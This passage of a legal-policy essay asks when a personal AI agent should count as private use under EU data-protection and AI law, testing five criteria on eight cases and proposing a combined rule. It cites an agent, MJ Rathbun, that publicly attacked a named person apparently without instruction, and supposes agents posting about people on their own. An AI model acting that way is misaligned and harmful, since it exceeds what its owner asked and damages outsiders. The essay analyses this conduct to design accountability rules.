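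This line differs from the one in the EU's AI Act, which depends mainly on the user's purpose. If MJ Rathbun's operator lived in the EU and had no professional purpose, the operator would probably be a private user under the Act. But the agent's public attack on Scott Shambaugh would probably fall outside the GDPR's household exemption, so the operator would have duties under the GDPR, subject to its special rules for journalism and other expression.

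Even when the owner is exempt, the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for household activities, which would include a company whose model processes the owner's letters.

The worst feature of the household exemption is the sudden jump in duties when it no longer applies. A person outside it has much the same duties as a company, including having a legal ground for using other people's information and telling them about that use. Authorities have mostly avoided the problem by not pursuing individuals. The working party considered lighter duties for them, such as basic security and respect for some of other people's rights, but worried about the burden on individuals and about officials looking into their private affairs.

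### Five ways to draw the line

A legislator could use at least five tests to decide whether an agent is personal.

- **Operator:** the agent is personal if a private individual, and not an organisation, starts it and can stop it.
- **Purpose:** the agent is personal if its owner doesn't use it for work or profit.
- **Location:** the agent is personal if it runs on a machine in its owner's home.
- **Power:** the agent is personal if it can spend little money, contact few new people and reach little sensitive data.
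- **Outsiders:** the agent is personal if it affects only its owner, the household and people who have agreed to deal with it.

Profit is a poor sign of professional purpose. The European Commission originally wanted to deny the household exemption to anyone with a "gainful interest". The working party objected that this would catch someone selling unwanted birthday presents online, or a child collecting sponsorship money for a charity run. Legislators dropped the phrase.

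An agent's location is hard to define because its parts can run in different places. The AEPD describes systems that run on the user's premises but keep some of their memory in the cloud, or that combine local and remote models. It notes that most agents use outside services. Where the model runs affects privacy, but not the harm to a stranger who receives an insulting message from the agent.

A line based on an agent's power could start from the Spanish guide's "rule of 2". Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* describes this rule as a warning against agents that combine uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action. A typical OpenClaw installation has all three, because it reads emails from strangers, can open private files and sends messages by itself. As a legal boundary, the rule would cover most households that run OpenClaw. It is more useful as advice, since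 an owner can remove one of the three by approving each message before it goes out.

The outsider test depends on what counts as agreement. A restaurant with an online booking form has invited customers to use it, and a friend who writes to the agent's owner expects an answer. A workable law would have to list the ways an agent can affect people who haven't agreed. The list could include publishing or sharing information about them, contacting them uninvited, monitoring them, and helping to make an important decision about them.

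### Eight hard cases

The table applies the tests to eight agents. "Personal" means the agent would qualify for any exemption or lighter rules the law gave individuals.

| Agent | Operator | Purpose | Location | Power | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A freelance translator's agent sorts her inbox and drafts replies to clients on her laptop | Personal | Not personal | Personal | Personal | Personal |
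| An employee's own agent answers customers from a work account, using a laptop at home | Unclear | Not personal | Personal | Not personal | Not personal |
| A parent's agent on a home computer keeps the family calendar and orders groceries | Personal | Personal | Personal | Personal | Personal |
| A volunteer-run food bank's agent, on a volunteer's home laptop, ranks 60 families for parcels | Not personal | Unclear | Personal | Personal | Not personal |
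| One hobbyist's 300 agents, on rented servers, comment on strangers' posts | Personal | Personal | Not personal | Not personal | Not personal |
| An agent on a home computer trades $40,000 of its owner's savings on an exchange | Personal | Unclear | Personal | Not personal | Personal |
| An unpaid hobbyist's agent, on a home computer, publishes attacks on named people under an invented name | Personal | Personal | Personal | Personal | Not personal |
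| A two-person bakery's only agent, on a laptop in the owner's flat, orders flour and answers customers | Not personal | Not personal | Personal | Personal | Personal |

The five tests give the same result only for the parent's agent. Even that agent would fail the outsider test if the parent also used it to score applicants for a nanny job.

Employees may often use their own agents at work. A Forrester analyst considered installing OpenClaw at home and couldn't find enough use for it, but immediately thought of dozens of uses at work (*Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*). In these cases it is unclear who the operator is, because the employee controls the agent while the employer controls the account. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025) notes a similar problem under the GDPR: the employer may be the controller of an assistant that isn't used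 purely privately. Forrester advises companies to state whether staff may use personal agents with work identities or data. Such a policy would also give a court some evidence about who was responsible.

The food bank is a hard case because its volunteers are unpaid but aren't running their own households. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) warns that voluntary work in an association can bring someone under the AI Act. Lindqvist's parish work similarly brought her under data protection law. The families have good reason to care about the ranking whether or not anyone earns money from it.

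The trading agent has a lot of power and little effect on outsiders. It could lose $40,000 overnight, but the money belongs to its owner, and other traders on an exchange have agreed to accept orders from strangers. Market rules already forbid both individuals and firms from manipulating prices.

Only the outsider test catches the agent that publishes under an invented name, which closely resembles MJ Rathbun. That is a strong reason to include the test in any rule. The test also treats the bakery's agent as personal, assuming customers know they are writing to an AI. Although it belongs to a business, the bakery's agent is less of a threat to other people than the hobbyist's 300. Similarly, one revision to the household exemption that van de Sloot sketches would cover small firms as well as individuals when harm is unlikely.

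### Evidence and evasion

A complaint usually starts with something the agent did, such as a post or an unwanted message. The person complaining can show it to a court or regulator, so the outsider test can often start from existing evidence. It may still be hard to prove that an agent was involved. An owner could claim to have written the post, but would then have to take responsibility for it, which is much of what the victim wanted.

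The operator and purpose tests are harder to apply at first because somebody has to find the agent's owner. After that, the purpose test is fairly manageable, since courts can look at invoices, contracts and tax records, and they already distinguish private from business activity in other areas of law. They could trace a company's payments to hobbyists who promote its products, but the purpose test would often miss an unpaid political campaign because there would be no payments to trace.

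The operator test is easy to evade, since companies can pay individuals to run agents for them and individuals can set up companies. It still helps in deciding whom to hold responsible, though that too may be disputed. The law firm Bristows asks whether the controller is the agent's developer or whoever gave it the task, and suggests that courts may find that the two share control.

An agent's power is easy to check when a bank or an email company keeps the records. Its permissions are harder to check because they are set on the owner's computer and can change in seconds. An owner could also split a large job among several agents that each look weak.

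The location test is the easiest to evade and the least useful. A website receives an internet address, which might belong to a home, a rented server or a service that hides the user's location. A company could also pass the test by having its staff run agents on laptops at home.

### A combined rule

A sensible rule would use purpose to identify institutional agents and effects on outsiders to limit the exemption for everyone else. It could work like this:

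1. If an organisation runs the agent, or someone uses it in their job or business, the rules for organisations apply. The duties depend on what the agent does.
2. If a private individual runs the agent for their own purposes, it is exempt while it affects only the household and people who have agreed to deal with it.
3. If the private agent publishes or passes on information about outsiders, contacts more than a small number of strangers, keeps watch on somebody, or helps to make an important decision about them, the owner takes on a few duties for that activity. The agent must identify itself as AI and give a working contact address. The owner must keep the relevant records and, after a justified complaint, correct the mistake or stop the agent.
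4. Banks, email companies and other services apply the numerical limits, so officials don't have to inspect homes.

Under this rule, the parent's agent is exempt, and so is the trading agent, though its owner's bank might cap how much it can move. The hobbyist with 300 agents and the one whose agent attacks people have the duties in step 3. The other four follow the rules for organisations, which should require very little of the translator or the bakery. The food bank should have to do more, because somebody needs to check how the agent ranks the families. The employer would be responsible for the employee's agent if it had allowed it or knew about it and did nothing; otherwise, the employee would be responsible.

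Legislators should write the triggers in step 3 as a list. Van de Sloot also sketches a version of the household exemption in which regulators weigh several factors, none of them decisive. That gives regulators more flexibility but makes it hard for ordinary owners to know in advance whether they are exempt. The American gun-kit rule, which used eight factors, had the same problem in court.

Companies would need at least the same duties when their agents affect outsiders, because current law leaves a gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that some agents are neither high-risk under the AI Act nor part of a physical product. EU law can require these agents to be secure, but no EU rule requires their makers to ensure in advance that normal use won't harm people. If legislators applied step 3 only to individuals, a hobbyist could face stricter duties than a bank whose agent did the same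 thing.

### When an agent crosses the line by itself

The most serious objection is that owners can't always know which side of the line their agent will end up on. Ryneš's camera was fixed in place, so he could see from the first day that it covered the footpath. An agent chooses many of its own steps, and MJ Rathbun may have attacked Shambaugh without being told to. A parent's exempt agent might publish a post about a teacher overnight, which would end the exemption and make the parent responsible for the post.

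Organisations have this problem too. Bristows notes that under data protection law, people should plan how they will use information before they start, which is difficult when they leave the details to an agent. But a company can ask a lawyer what to allow, while the parent may not know the rule exists.

The combined rule partly answers this objection because the duty to correct a mistake or stop the agent begins only after a justified complaint. The parent wouldn't break the rule just because the agent published something unexpected, but would break it by ignoring the teacher's justified request to take the post down. The disclosure, the contact address and the record-keeping would have to be in place beforehand, but agent software could provide all three by default.

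Owners also have more control than the objection suggests. The AEPD attributes an agent's behaviour to its developers, the people who configure it, and the user who chooses its goals and tools. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home usually configures it and chooses its goals and tools. They may be unable to predict a particular post, but they can decide whether the agent needs approval to post in public. An owner who wants to stay exempt can require approval for public posts and messages to strangers.

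A contact address would not have prevented the first post attacking Shambaugh, and a dishonest operator could have removed the address. But if the operator was honest, Shambaugh could have used it to ask for a correction the same day.

People could also use the complaint system to stop legitimate activity. The man who complained about Ryneš's camera was a suspect in the attack on Ryneš's house. A landlord might similarly demand that a tenant stop using an agent to record the landlord's public statements about a dangerous building. A complaint should therefore count as justified only if the agent's owner has no good reason for the activity, or if the harm to the complainant outweighs that reason. The tenant could then keep the agent running while a regulator or court decided, unless the landlord could show that waiting would cause serious harm.
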